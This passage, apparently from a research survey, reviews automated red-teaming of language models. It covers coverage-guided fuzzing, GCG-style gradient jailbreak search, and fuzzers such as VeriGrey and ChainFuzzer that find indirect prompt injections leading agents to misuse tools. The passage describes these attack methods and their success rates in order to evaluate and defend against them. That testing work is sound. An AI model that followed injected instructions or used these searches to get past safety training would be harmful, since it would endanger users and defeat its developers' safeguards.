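Policy coverage can't guide a search the way branch coverage does, because a harm category gives no signal until the model has failed. It is more useful for deciding where to focus the next round of testing.

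The basic version of Hu's method does not even use the loop. It has a language model generate thousands of prompts at once and alters none of them. With the same amount of compute, this worked better than methods that refine a few prompts step by step. The agent-written input generators in Vikram's experiment did not need feedback either.

### What companies have published about their own methods

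Hu and colleagues' work at Meta shows one way a developer might use such a tool repeatedly. After each round of red-teaming, they trained one of Meta's Llama models to refuse the successful prompts, then retrained the attacking model against the updated target. The attacker's average success rate fell from 48.4% to 42.1% after one round of safety training and to 39.4% after two. Most of the weakness remained after training on those prompts, so a single round of testing and repair would have given a false sense of security.

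Goel, Wu and colleagues (2025), all at Amazon Web Services, also published a text-level fuzzer, *TurboFuzzLLM*, which improves on earlier template fuzzers. They report attack success rates of at least 95% on public sets of harmful questions, with GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo among the targets. They used the results to strengthen defences against such attacks.

Both tools need only black-box access, although Meta has the weights of its own models. This suggests that developers find text-level search practical enough to work on even when they could use gradients. But the papers describe research methods, and they don't show how either company tested its models before release or that its developers have given up on white-box methods.

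### Agents and their tool calls

An agent is a language model that a program connects to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. The model decides which tool to use, the program runs it, and the model reads the result before deciding what to do next. A tester can log each of these steps, which restores something like the trace that a fuzzer gets from ordinary software.

Agents are also vulnerable to indirect prompt injection. An attacker places instructions in a web page or an email, and the agent follows them when it reads them while working for someone else. In *VeriGrey*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a grey-box fuzzer that searches for such injections, so that developers can find them before attackers do.

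VeriGrey argues that branch coverage is the wrong signal for an agent, even though an agent contains ordinary code. The surrounding program may execute the same lines whether the model reads a file or overwrites one, because that choice happens inside the model, where branch coverage doesn't register it. VeriGrey therefore records the sequence of tools the agent calls. The argument is plausible, but the experiments don't test it directly because they include no version guided by branch coverage.

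VeriGrey's loop is otherwise close to AFL's. A tester gives the agent an ordinary task and places an injected text where one of the agent's tools will return it. If the agent carries out the injected instruction, VeriGrey saves the text as a finding. If it doesn't, but its sequence of tool calls is new, VeriGrey adds the text to the pool. The number of times VeriGrey then alters a text goes up by one for a new tool, one for a new step from one tool to another, and one for a new sequence.

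Suppose the agent has so far only read an email, and a new text makes it read the email and then open the address book. The tool, the step and the sequence are all new, so VeriGrey alters that text three times. If another text then makes the agent read the email, open the address book and read the email again, only the last step and the sequence are new, so VeriGrey alters that text twice.

This signal could mislead the search in two ways. Zhang and colleagues record each call with its arguments, such as a file name. If any change in the arguments makes a sequence new, an agent that looks up a slightly different phrase will seem to have done something new. Top-k patterns failed for a similar reason. VeriGrey also runs each text only once, and agents vary from run to run, so a new sequence may be due to chance rather than the text.

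### What VeriGrey's feedback adds

Zhang and colleagues tested VeriGrey on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, messaging, travel and banking settings. Each task had its own search, limited to 100 runs of the agent, with an average of 8.7 injected goals. A program checked whether the agent had achieved each goal, for example by sending a particular message, so the experiment did not rely on a language model as judge.

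The table gives the share of injected goals that each method achieved at least once.

| Model inside the agent | Black-box baseline | VeriGrey | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% | 33.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% | 10.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 67.6% | 81.7% | 14.1 |

These gains don't measure feedback alone, because the baseline lacks both the tool-call signal and VeriGrey's improved method of rewriting texts. Zhang and colleagues wrote the baseline themselves because the code for the black-box tool that inspired it was not available. In each row, the same model rewrote the texts and ran the agent, so the differences between rows may partly reflect how well each model writes injected texts.

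Zhang and colleagues also switched off each improvement separately in tests with GPT-4.1. AgentDojo grades its goals by how many steps they take and how sensitive the action is.

| Version | Easy goals | Hard goals | All goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box baseline | 55.2% | 11.3% | 37.7% |
| Feedback, ordinary rewriting | 60.2% | 13.4% | 44.0% |
| No feedback, improved rewriting | 79.1% | 21.6% | 59.6% |
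| Both | 88.1% | 43.3% | 70.7% |

Removing feedback from the full version lowered the success rate by 11.1 points overall and by 21.7 points on hard goals, where the rate halved. Removing the improved rewriting lowered the overall rate by about 27 points, so better ways of altering the text mattered more than a better way of choosing which text to alter.

The two improvements also depend on each other. On hard goals, feedback added only about 2 points to the baseline but 21.7 points once the rewriting was good. The 2 points are approximate because the baseline's rewriting instructions may differ slightly from those in the second row. Feedback probably helps little until the injected text gets the agent to cooperate. If the agent ignores the text, its tool calls don't change, so they provide no useful feedback. Once it starts to follow the instructions, each further step produces a new tool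 call that the search can build on. Coverage helps ordinary fuzzers in the same situation.

VeriGrey also uses feedback to rewrite failed texts. The model that rewrites a text receives the tool calls it produced, so it can identify where the attempt failed, which AFL's random mutations can't do. The 11.1 points may reflect these informed rewrites as well as better seed selection.

A smaller test used Gemini CLI, a coding agent from Google, with ten injected goals. VeriGrey achieved nine and the baseline six. On one of the goals that only VeriGrey achieved, the agent tried twice to follow the injected instructions and failed, using a different command each time, before a later attempt succeeded. Ten goals are too few to measure the size of the advantage, but in this case the tool calls revealed intermediate steps that a pass-or-fail verdict would hide.

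VeriGrey's advantage shrank when Zhang and colleagues limited the agent to the tools its ordinary task required. On a third of AgentDojo, this defence reduced VeriGrey's success rate from 69.7% to 17.4% and the baseline's from 41.2% to 12.8%. With fewer tools, the agent can do less harm, and the search has fewer new sequences to find.

### Following data from tool to tool

VeriGrey watches what the agent does but doesn't examine the code of its tools. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) starts from that code and looks for weaknesses that appear only when an agent combines several tools. For example, an agent may search the web for a software fix, download a file, save it and run it. Each step is reasonable for the task, but together they let a stranger's file run on the user's computer.

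ChainFuzzer first finds tools that can perform seriously damaging operations, such as running a command, and checks each tool's code to see whether its input can reach the operation. It then works backwards to find other tools whose output could supply that input, either directly or through a shared file or database. This resembles taint tracking, except that ChainFuzzer follows data between tools by analysing their code and descriptions instead of tracing bytes as a program runs. In a hand-checked sample, 91.5% of the tool chains it proposed were correct.

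Next, ChainFuzzer has to make the agent call those tools in that order. It writes a request, compares the resulting tool calls with the intended chain, and revises the request if they differ. These revisions raised the share of completed chains from 27% to 95%. The search is directed, like AFLGo's, but its feedback is more detailed because the log shows the exact step at which the agent departed from the intended chain.

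Finally, ChainFuzzer sends test data along the chain and checks for a harmful effect at the end, such as a command that ran. It tested 20 open-source agents with 998 tools in total and found 365 distinct vulnerabilities across 19 of them. Of these vulnerabilities, 302 required more than one tool, so testing each tool separately would have missed most of the vulnerabilities.

The 365 cover two situations. In some attacks, the agent reads harmful data in outside content, which endangers an innocent user. In others, the user is the attacker and types the request directly, which matters mainly when the agent runs on someone else's server. Many of these weaknesses are also ordinary software flaws, such as a tool that passes unchecked text to a command line. Whether an attacker can reach such a flaw depends on the language model, but a developer can fix the flaw in the tool's code without retraining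 the model.

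## Does new internal activity mean new behaviour?

Coverage-guided search on a language model assumes that a prompt is more worth exploring if it produces unfamiliar activations. AFL relies on the same assumption about code branches, and researchers have tested that assumption on ordinary software for years. Their results are a useful standard for judging activations as a guide for search.

### How well coverage predicts bugs in software

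A test can't reveal a bug in code that it never runs. But running the faulty code isn't always enough, because the input may produce values that don't trigger the bug. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how closely coverage correlates with finding bugs.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, drew 31,000 random test suites from the developers' tests for five large Java programs and counted how many small artificial faults each suite detected. Suites with higher coverage detected more faults, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.95. But a suite with more tests usually covers more code and detects more faults, whether or not coverage itself matters. Among suites of equal size, the correlation was typically low to moderate. It was about zero for the date library Joda Time and between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, which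 handles Microsoft documents.

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), including Holmes, disputed this result. They objected to how the earlier study grouped test suites by size, and found a very strong correlation in their own experiments.

Fuzzers give a more direct test. In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) ran ten fuzzers on 24 C programs, running each fuzzer on each program 20 times for 23 hours. Coverage was very strongly correlated with the number of bugs found, but ranking the fuzzers by coverage matched ranking them by bugs found only moderately (0.49, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation). Even where the differences in both coverage and bugs found were statistically significant, the fuzzer with higher coverage found fewer bugs on 10 to 15% of programs.

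Some of that disagreement arises because bugs are rare, so a fuzzer's bug count depends heavily on which programs are in the test. *In Bugs We Trust?* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) split the programs into random halves and checked how well a ranking of fuzzers on one half predicted the bug ranking on the other. On FuzzBench, Google's platform for comparing fuzzers, coverage predicted the bug ranking better than bug counts did. On Magma, a benchmark built for counting bugs, the two predicted it equally well.

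In software, coverage is an imperfect guide but a good one, partly because unexecuted code can't fail. Most language models have no equivalent of unexecuted code, because a standard model uses nearly all its weights to process every token. We therefore need separate evidence that activation coverage is a good guide for language models.

### Early doubts from image models

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether higher neuron coverage goes with more errors in eight models that read digits, recognised objects or steered cars. They took two standard methods for altering images to cause errors and added a term that spreads activity over more neurons. Across 2,095 sets of altered images, they made 64 comparisons between neuron coverage and the number of errors. Only two showed a strong positive correlation,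 and 33 showed a negative correlation. Higher coverage also tended to make the images look less natural.

This is evidence against maximising neuron coverage, which is slightly different from using coverage to decide which inputs to keep, as a fuzzer does. A fuzzer doesn't have to give up an input that causes an error to keep one that activates a new neuron.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for the earlier, more favourable results. Inputs that cause errors are spread throughout the space that these criteria divide into small cells, so a tool that attacks the model while raising coverage will find errors wherever it searches. Those errors are probably due mostly to the attack.

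### Errors compared with harmless noise

Ren and colleagues studied coverage in three kinds of language model. Encoders, such as BERT, read a text and label it. Decoders, such as GPT-2 and Llama-2, continue a text, as chatbots do. T5 combines an encoder with a decoder. The tasks were sorting news stories, judging the sentiment of reviews, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, translating, and summarising.

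They tested seven criteria. Neuron coverage and two versions of layer-wise covariance were among them. Three others first record the range of each neuron's activation on the training data:

- **Multisection coverage** divides each neuron's range into k equal parts and counts the parts that the tests reach.
- **Boundary coverage** counts how often the tests push a neuron above or below its range.
- **Strong activation coverage** counts only the upper end.

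The last criterion, causality-aware coverage, estimates which neurons influence which in the next layer and counts the links that the tests reveal.

In their main classification experiment, Ren and colleagues took 5,000 texts that a model had labelled correctly and altered each in two ways. The first used small changes to letters or words that left the model's answer the same. The second used standard attack tools to make the answer wrong. In one question, misspelling "How" as "Htow" had no effect, while misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" flipped the answer. If coverage detects errors, the second set of altered texts should raise it much more than the first.

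The table shows the rise in coverage for the decoders, in percentage points.

| Criterion | Harmless changes | Changes that caused errors |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Multisection coverage, k = 100 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Strong activation coverage | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| Causality-aware coverage | 0.1 | 0.6 |

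Boundary coverage rose by about 22 points when the model made errors, but harmless typos raised it almost as much. Across all criteria and all three kinds of model, coverage rose by an average of 4.6 points for harmless changes and 4.8 for errors. Ren and colleagues give the average difference as 0.32 points in their summary and 0.28 in their results, while the rounded entries in their table average 0.23. On any of these figures, nearly all the increase came from the text being new rather than from the model making errors.

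Decoders, the kind of model that most resembles a chatbot, gave a better result than the average at a threshold of 0.75. Errors raised their neuron coverage about twice as much as harmless changes did. For the other two kinds of model, the gap between errors and harmless changes was only 0.2 points.

### What coverage does measure

The criteria were much better at detecting variety. Ren and colleagues compared a set of 5,000 different texts with sets of near-copies, made by repeatedly altering a small sample of texts slightly. A good criterion should score the varied set highest, and a larger set of near-copies above a smaller one. The scores followed this order in 26 of 33 combinations of model and criterion on the classification tasks, and in 18 of 22 on translation and summarisation.

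The mix of categories also affected coverage. With a threshold of 0.75, 2,500 texts from one category covered 59.0% of BERT's neurons. Adding 2,500 more from the same category raised this to 67.5%, while adding 2,500 from another category raised it to 83.0%. Coverage followed this order, as expected, in 30 of 33 combinations.

A fuzzer uses an oracle to identify failures and coverage only to choose which inputs to alter further. The comparison with harmless noise is therefore a stricter test than a coverage criterion has to pass to be useful for fuzzing. A criterion that failed it could still help by keeping the pool of inputs varied, but finding out whether it does requires running the search.

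### Coverage as a guide to search

Ren and colleagues did this too. They generated 10,000 altered texts from 1,000 originals by swapping in synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. In the guided versions, an altered text that raised coverage went back into the pool to be altered again.

| Guidance | Errors in 10,000 texts |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
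| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| All three | 2,045 |

All three criteria together raised the error rate from 15.89% to 20.45%, an increase of 4.56 percentage points, or 29% more errors. The paper's introduction gives the increase as 3.35%, which doesn't match these counts. Neuron coverage alone produced only 15 more errors than no guidance, well within the range of chance. The pattern was similar in translation and summarisation, where the altered texts lowered BLEU, a score for how closely the output matches a reference text, by 7.11% without guidance and 10.65% with all three criteria.

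However, the larger gain may come from changing the same text repeatedly rather than from coverage. As Ren and colleagues describe the unguided version, it alters only the original texts. The guided versions can alter a text that has already been changed, and a text with five changes is more likely to confuse a model than a text with one. This would also explain the ranking. Neuron coverage is often close to its maximum, so few texts increase it and return to the pool, whereas a text that can count as new in three ways will often return. A fairer baseline would return texts to the pool at random, at the same rate as the guided version it is compared with.

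The comparison also held the number of texts constant rather than the running time. Guiding the search by all three criteria took about 265 seconds on the classification tasks and more than two hours on translation and summarisation. Ren and colleagues give no time for unguided search, which could have tried more texts while the guided search was measuring coverage.

This study provides only indirect evidence about harmful output. All the errors were wrong labels or poor translations and summaries, and the models weren't refusing any requests. The attacks changed letters and words, while an attack on a chatbot usually changes the meaning or framing of a request. Ren and colleagues leave prompt injection to future work and expect it to need different methods.

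### Too little is new, or too much

A coverage criterion can saturate, which makes it useless as feedback. With a threshold of 0.25, the 5,000 original texts already covered 100% of BERT's neurons, to three decimal places. A fuzzer starting from those texts would find no new coverage, so it would add nothing to its pool and keep altering the same seeds at random.

The opposite failure is over-sensitivity, where almost every input counts as new. This happened with top-k patterns in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. Boundary coverage has a milder form of the problem, since typos that don't change the answer raise it by about 20 points.

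A tester can often avoid both failures by changing a setting. Multisection coverage of Llama-2 was 98.9% when each neuron's range was split into ten parts and 87.5% when it was split into a hundred, so the finer split leaves more for new inputs to cover. Layer-wise covariance is harder to fix. In the classification tests, the basic version's score fell whenever Ren and colleagues added texts that caused errors, and the other version's score depended on the order of the texts. Kim and colleagues found the same two flaws.

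Even a well-adjusted criterion may not help find failures. With a threshold of 0.75, neuron coverage of BERT was 83.0%, so it had not saturated, and altered texts raised it by only a few points, so it wasn't over-sensitive. But across the encoders, harmless changes raised it by 2.4 points and changes that caused errors raised it by 2.6. Coverage rose when the text was new, but the rise had little to do with whether the model failed. Branch coverage is less prone to this problem because a new branch means the program has run different instructions.

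### Why the two studies disagree

Zhou and colleagues found that attack prompts raised neuron coverage about five times as much as paraphrases did. Their results seem to contradict those of Ren and colleagues, but the two studies made different comparisons. Zhou's attack prompts differed from the paraphrases in both style and purpose, while Ren's two sets had similar changes and differed in whether the model made an error. Most of the effect disappeared once the style of the text was roughly constant.

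Unusual text can therefore raise coverage even if, among equally unusual texts, those that cause failures raise it only slightly more than the others. The effect of unusual text would explain why attacks raised coverage even in Pythia-12B, which had no trained refusals to bypass.

Ren's study doesn't settle the question for refusals, because the two teams also measured activations differently. Ren's team averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens in the text, which could hide a strong response to one word. Zhou's team used the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its reply, where a coming refusal might show most clearly. To tell whether activity at that token reflects a prompt's style or its effect, a tester could compare attack prompts that succeed with similar ones that fail.

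### Expert routes as branches

Some language models have parts that don't run on every input. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain several blocks of weights, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Unlike a neuron below a threshold, an unused expert has no effect on that token's result. A flaw confined to one expert would stay hidden until the router sent a token to that expert, just as a bug stays hidden in code that hasn't run.

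In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) recorded the top-scoring expert for each token in every layer and called the sequence a path. With 24 layers and 16 experts per layer, there are 16²⁴, or about 10²⁹, possible paths. Tokens followed only a tiny fraction of them, and common paths specialised in particular kinds of token, such as punctuation, people's names or verbs like "said".

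That sounds promising for coverage, since a fuzzer needs a list on which many inputs share entries. But Gu and colleagues measured about seven million tokens, which can't use more than seven million paths however the model routes them. A better guide is the entropy of the paths, which measures how evenly the tokens spread over them:

H = −Σ P(path) × log₂ P(path).

If each of the 7 million tokens took a different path, H would be log₂(7,000,000), or about 22.7 bits. Gu and colleagues measured 22.2 bits for a model with ordinary routers. If they calculated this directly from the observed paths, the tokens were about as spread out as if they had been divided evenly among 4.8 million paths, with roughly one and a half tokens per path. A fuzzer that counted whole paths would therefore treat a large share of tokens as new, so this criterion would be over-sensitive, as it is with top-k patterns.

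Many of these paths also seem to be interchangeable. Gu and colleagues briefly trained a model with a modified router, then restricted it to the 500 most common paths for the rest of its training. It scored 48.86% on a set of standard tasks, compared with 48.71% for a model without the restriction. Evidently, two tokens can take different paths without any important difference in what the model does.

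Counting single experts would have the opposite problem, because a modest set of prompts would probably reach them all. There are only 384 (24 × 16), and developers usually train the routers to spread tokens among the experts.

AFL avoids both extremes by recording pairs of neighbouring blocks instead of whole paths. The equivalent here would be pairs of experts in neighbouring layers. This model has 5,888 of them (23 × 16 × 16), which is within the 2,000 to 10,000 branches that AFL's author estimated for a typical program. But a prompt of 100 tokens makes 2,300 moves from one layer to the next, so the fuzzer might soon have seen all the common pairs. Only rare pairs would then be left to guide it, and these may reflect unusual words more than unusual behaviour. Gu and colleagues wanted to train better models and did not look for failures, so they did not test this idea.

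### Sparse features as branches

A sparse autoencoder offers units with clearer meanings. It is a small network that takes a model's activations x and rewrites them as a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero. Each entry in z is a feature, and ideally it responds to one recognisable pattern, such as a topic or a tone. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where x̂ is the autoencoder's attempt to rebuild x from the list. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using too many features at once.

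Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, used such features to measure coverage. They took a large reference collection of texts for a task and had a language model pick out the relevant features that these texts activated. The coverage of a smaller dataset is the share of those features that it also activates:

coverage = (relevant features active in the dataset) / (relevant features active in the reference collection).

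They then used the missing features as targets. For each one, they had a language model write texts to match the feature's description, then used the autoencoder to confirm which texts activated the feature. Angora similarly targets untried branches. The descriptions also let a tester judge whether a missing feature is related to harm. Newly active neurons seldom have such descriptions.

This coverage correlated at 0.95 with how well models performed after training on the data. In one test, 2,000 texts written to cover missing features worked about as well as 300,000 from an earlier method. These results are strong evidence that the features capture something useful about a dataset, but the purpose was to choose training data, and texts that train a model well may not be good at making it fail.

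Feature coverage also depends on choices that branch coverage avoids. Li and colleagues set a threshold for when a feature counts as active, and they list only features that appear in the reference texts. If those texts include no example of some kind of harm, the features related to that harm may never become targets. The safety-related coverage that Wei and colleagues built from 100 harmful prompts has the same limitation. Sparse features come with useful descriptions, which expert pairs mostly lack, but only the expert pairs can be listed completely.

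### An experiment that would settle the question

Each existing study leaves out a comparison that would show whether coverage helps find harmful output. A better experiment would run the same search several times with the same seeds, prompt-rewriting method and judge, changing only the rule for which failed prompts to keep. The coverage rule would need to beat three others.

| Rule for keeping a failed prompt | What it would show if coverage found more failures |
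|---|---|
| At random, as often as the coverage version does | The gain does not come from rewriting the same prompt repeatedly |
| If its text differs most from earlier prompts | Activations add something that the text alone does not |
| If a judge rates the reply as closer to harmful | Coverage is worth using even where a tester can score replies |

Every version should get the same total computing time, including the time to measure coverage. Before the search, the experimenters should check how often the criterion counts a paraphrase as new, and whether it separates attack prompts from harmless requests in the same templates. These checks would reveal saturation or over-sensitivity before the search wasted computing time. The targets should be current models with safety training, including at least one mixture-of-experts model. The newest target in Zhou's and Ren's studies dates from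 2024.

The score should be the number of distinct failures, since a search could otherwise win by finding one weakness and rewording it repeatedly. In software, Böhme and colleagues collected 341,595 bug reports. Automatic sorting reduced these to 409, and two engineers then reduced them to 235 separate bugs. Distinct failures would be rare, so the experiment would also need many repeated runs. Like Madadi and colleagues, the experimenters could check whether the same rule wins on two random halves of the harm categories.

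If coverage beat random selection but did not beat a simple measure of how new the text was, testers could get the same benefit without access to the model's weights.

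## What does a gradient say about swapping one token for another?

Gradients suit program inputs better than text, although both are discrete. A byte has 256 possible values, with nothing between 3 and 4. Angora's gradient still works because the bytes it changes usually encode numbers, and numbers have an order. Going from 3 to 4 is the smallest change the input allows, and because the program does arithmetic on the number, the effect of that step is usually a fair guide to the effect of the next one.

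Some bytes lack this property. In a PNG file, one byte gives the colour type: 2 means full colour, 3 means a palette, and 4 means greyscale with transparency. Adding 1 to that byte switches to an unrelated format, so the resulting change in f can't be used to predict the effect of the next step.

Every token is like that byte. Its number is only its place in the vocabulary list, so token 5,000 might be part of a German word and token 5,001 a bracket used in code. Embeddings are more orderly, since related tokens often have similar vectors and the loss changes smoothly as a vector changes. But no text produces a vector slightly to one side of "please", so a tester can only switch to another token, whose vector may be far away.

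### A jump that is too long

Suppose each embedding is a single number e and the loss is (e − 1)². The current token has e = 0, so the loss is 1 and the gradient, 2(e − 1), is −2. The search estimates how much a swap would change the loss by multiplying this gradient by the change in e.

| Replacement token | Estimated change in loss | Estimated loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0.25 |
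| e = 1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| e = 4 | −8 | −7 | 9 |

The token at 4 gets the best estimate, yet it is the only one of the three that makes the loss worse. Its estimated loss of −7 is not even possible, since a square can't be negative. For a jump of length d, the true change is −2d + d², and the estimate leaves out the d². That omission is 0.25 for the nearest token and 16 for the farthest. For real embeddings the same expansion reads

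ΔL = g·d + ½ dᵀHd + …,

where g is the gradient, d is the difference between the two embeddings, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope itself changes along the way. GCG ranks swaps by the first term alone.

Angora could easily minimize this function, because it could try a shorter step after overshooting the minimum. A token search can't shorten a jump from 0 to 4 if the vocabulary has no token in between.

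When embeddings have more than one number, the direction of a jump also matters. *TAO-Attack* (2026) points out that GCG's ranking combines how well a jump lines up with the downhill direction and how long the jump is. Suppose the gradient is (−1, 0), so the loss falls fastest as the first number rises. A token that differs from the current one by (1, 0) gets an estimated loss change of −1. A token that differs by (2, 5) gets −2 and ranks higher, although most of its jump is sideways. The loss is flat in that sideways direction at the starting point, but it may not stay flat for five units.

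The gradient of a language model can predict the effects of small changes quite accurately. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) reports a test on eight written-out solutions to school maths problems. The experimenters shrank the vector of one token inside one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and measured how much less likely the correct answer became. The median effect was within about 10% of the gradient's prediction. However, the test covered only the vectors with the largest effects, and individual predictions can be poor even when the median is close. The test also only shortened vectors, whereas a swap replaces a vector with one that points in a different direction. Still, the result suggests that most of the error in predicting swaps comes from the large change between the two tokens' vectors, rather than from gradients being generally unreliable in these models.

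### How far 512 trial runs reach

GCG's trial runs catch such errors, but they test very few swaps. With 20 open positions and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are 2.56 million possible single swaps, and GCG usually tries 512 of them per step, or 0.02%. Trying them all would make each step take 5,000 times as long, and a search may need hundreds of steps. If the loss would fall only when two particular tokens changed together, there would be about 3 trillion pairs of swaps to search.

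GCG's standard form uses the gradient to shortlist the 256 most promising tokens for each position. This gives 5,120 swaps and rules out the other 99.8%. The search then draws a tenth of the shortlist at random, ignoring the order within it, so the gradient helps only if good swaps are more common on the shortlist than off it.

Trials of candidate swaps take most of the time. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) calls the gradient "by no means an accurate estimation" of the loss after a swap. It reports 9.2 seconds per step for Llama-2-7B-Chat on one A100 graphics processor, which works out to about 56 trials a second, far fewer than Angora runs on ordinary programs. The same text gets the same loss each time because the loss is computed from the model's probabilities, not from a sampled reply.

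Probe sampling speeds up the search by first screening the swaps with a much smaller model, GPT-2. GPT-2 computes the loss for all 512 swaps, while the target computes it for a small random sample. The more closely the two models' rankings of the sample agree, the fewer swaps the search passes to the target, choosing those with the lowest GPT-2 loss. Time per step fell from 9.2 to 2.6 seconds, and adding simulated annealing, a standard technique, reduced it to 1.6.

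The search also succeeded on 81% of harmful requests with probe sampling alone, compared with 69% for ordinary GCG, although the test counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the extra randomness keeps a greedy search from settling too early. GPT-2 never had safety training, so its losses can't reflect refusals. Its usefulness as a screen suggests that a good swap often works simply by making the target sentence a more natural continuation of the text.

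### Does a good rank mean a good swap?

The most direct measurement comes from a search with a harmless goal. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) searched for short texts that strongly activate a chosen sparse autoencoder feature in Gemma-2-2B. They took intermediate texts from saved GCG runs for 50 features and tried new token swaps on them. The new tokens came from the 1,024 with the best gradient ranks, from those to which the model gave high probability at that position, or from the whole vocabulary at random. The researchers recorded the gradient rank of every swap that raised the feature's activation.

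Among the 1,024 best-ranked tokens, improvements were almost equally common at every rank. A token near the bottom of this list was nearly as likely to help as one near the top. But the top ranks held a disproportionate share of the total improvement, because a few of their swaps helped a great deal. Among tokens drawn from the whole vocabulary, those with better ranks also produced more improvements. So the gradient is a coarse filter that occasionally picks out an excellent swap. (The 1,024 are already the best 0.4% of Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens, so a flat pattern among them doesn't make the filter useless.)

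The errors were also partly systematic. The gradient ranked certain common tokens highly more often than chance would explain, and it ranked some helpful swaps very low. Most of the lowest-ranked tokens were punctuation and formatting marks. A search that relied on the shortlist would never try them, however many steps it ran.

Cardoso and colleagues also ran GCG several times from the same starting text, this time on 50 features chosen to include more of the difficult ones. The median gap between the best and worst run was 20% of the highest activation that ordinary text produces. The runs differed only in which swaps happened to be tried, so comparing search methods using one run of each means little.

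If long jumps cause the errors, a search that makes only short ones should do better. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses such a search to find glitch tokens, which are tokens that a model can't repeat on request. It starts from one token and computes how uncertain that token makes the model about the next word. It then uses the gradient to estimate this uncertainty for the 32 tokens with the nearest embeddings, checks the eight with the highest estimates, and continues from the one that makes the model most uncertain. On ten models, it found an average of 612 glitch tokens in its first 1,000 checks, compared with 554 for Magikarp, a method that looks for unusual embeddings.

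GlitchMiner's results generally got worse as the neighbourhood grew, and they dropped sharply when it searched the whole vocabulary. The GlitchMiner paper takes this as evidence that the gradient estimate is inaccurate for distant tokens. But it also cites earlier work showing that glitch tokens often sit close together among the embeddings. If so, searching near a known glitch token would help even if the gradient were useless. A version that picked eight of the 32 neighbours at random would have separated the two explanations. A search that can only replace a token with a close neighbour may also never reach a very different token that works much better.

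### Random swaps at equal cost

A fairer test of the gradient keeps the rest of GCG unchanged and draws the shortlist at random. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025), a study of defences against prompt injection, ran this test on 50 examples in which the goal was to make a model print a fixed word. The gradient-guided and random versions started from the same text, ran for 500 steps and tried 512 swaps per step.

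In single runs, one version often did much better than the other, but the differences mostly disappeared when Pandya's team averaged over several starting texts. In the most heavily averaged comparison, the gradient version's best loss averaged 0.2 lower, with a standard deviation of 2.5 across the examples. The standard error is therefore about 0.35, so the result is consistent with no benefit. The experiment followed the test set-up for models trained to ignore injected instructions, and that training may leave unusually little for a gradient to detect. Pandya and colleagues blame the loss, which measures only the probability of the target words, and think gradients can be useful with a different loss.

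In a larger comparison, *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) gave 14 search methods the same amount of computation, roughly that of one original GCG run, on four open models with 8 to 26 billion parameters. It ran each method 45 times per model and ranked the methods by the lowest loss each reached. Comparing four of these methods separates the role of the gradient from that of the trial runs fairly well.

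| Method | Source of the candidate swaps | Trial runs | Average rank among 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Gradient | Yes | About 3 |
| GCG | Gradient | Yes | About 4.5 |
| RAL | Random numbers in place of the gradient | Yes | About 5 |
| HotFlip | Gradient | No | Last |

The version of HotFlip in this test always makes the swap with the best estimate, without checking it. It did significantly worse than every other method, as we would expect from the example with (e − 1)². RAL uses no gradient but checks its swaps, and it did about as well as GCG. Most of GCG's success therefore comes from checking its swaps.

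The gradient still helps somewhat. RAL, which is PAL with the gradient removed, ranked about two places lower than PAL, more than the 1.48 needed for statistical significance. Some of that gap may exist because PAL tried 128 swaps per step and RAL only 32. The ranks also don't show how far apart the losses were. When Ben-Tov and Sharif compared the methods again on models that turn text into vectors for search engines, the top three all used gradients.

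A developer who already has the weights has good reason to use the gradient even if it helps only a little. A backward pass takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes, so computing the gradient adds less than 1% to the compute for a step with 512 trials. RAL's result matters more for an outsider, because it suggests that a search could work about as well as GCG if a service returned the probability of a chosen reply.

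The other common reply, that backpropagation gives an exact gradient while Angora only estimates one, is weaker. Ciosek and colleagues replaced GCG's exact gradient with a rough prediction that a linear formula computes from the model's activations during an ordinary run. They argue that the prediction needn't be exact because the method still uses the true loss to choose which swap to keep. If a rough gradient is enough, exactness can't be the main advantage of GCG's gradient over Angora's.

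### Problems where the gradient clearly helps, and where it doesn't

The gradient can greatly speed up the search for a model's input text when its hidden states, the vectors the model computes for each position, are known. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) reports a test on 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, using GPT-2 Small. A search that used the gradient to choose which tokens to try first recovered every prompt exactly, while trying tokens in random order took too long to be practical.

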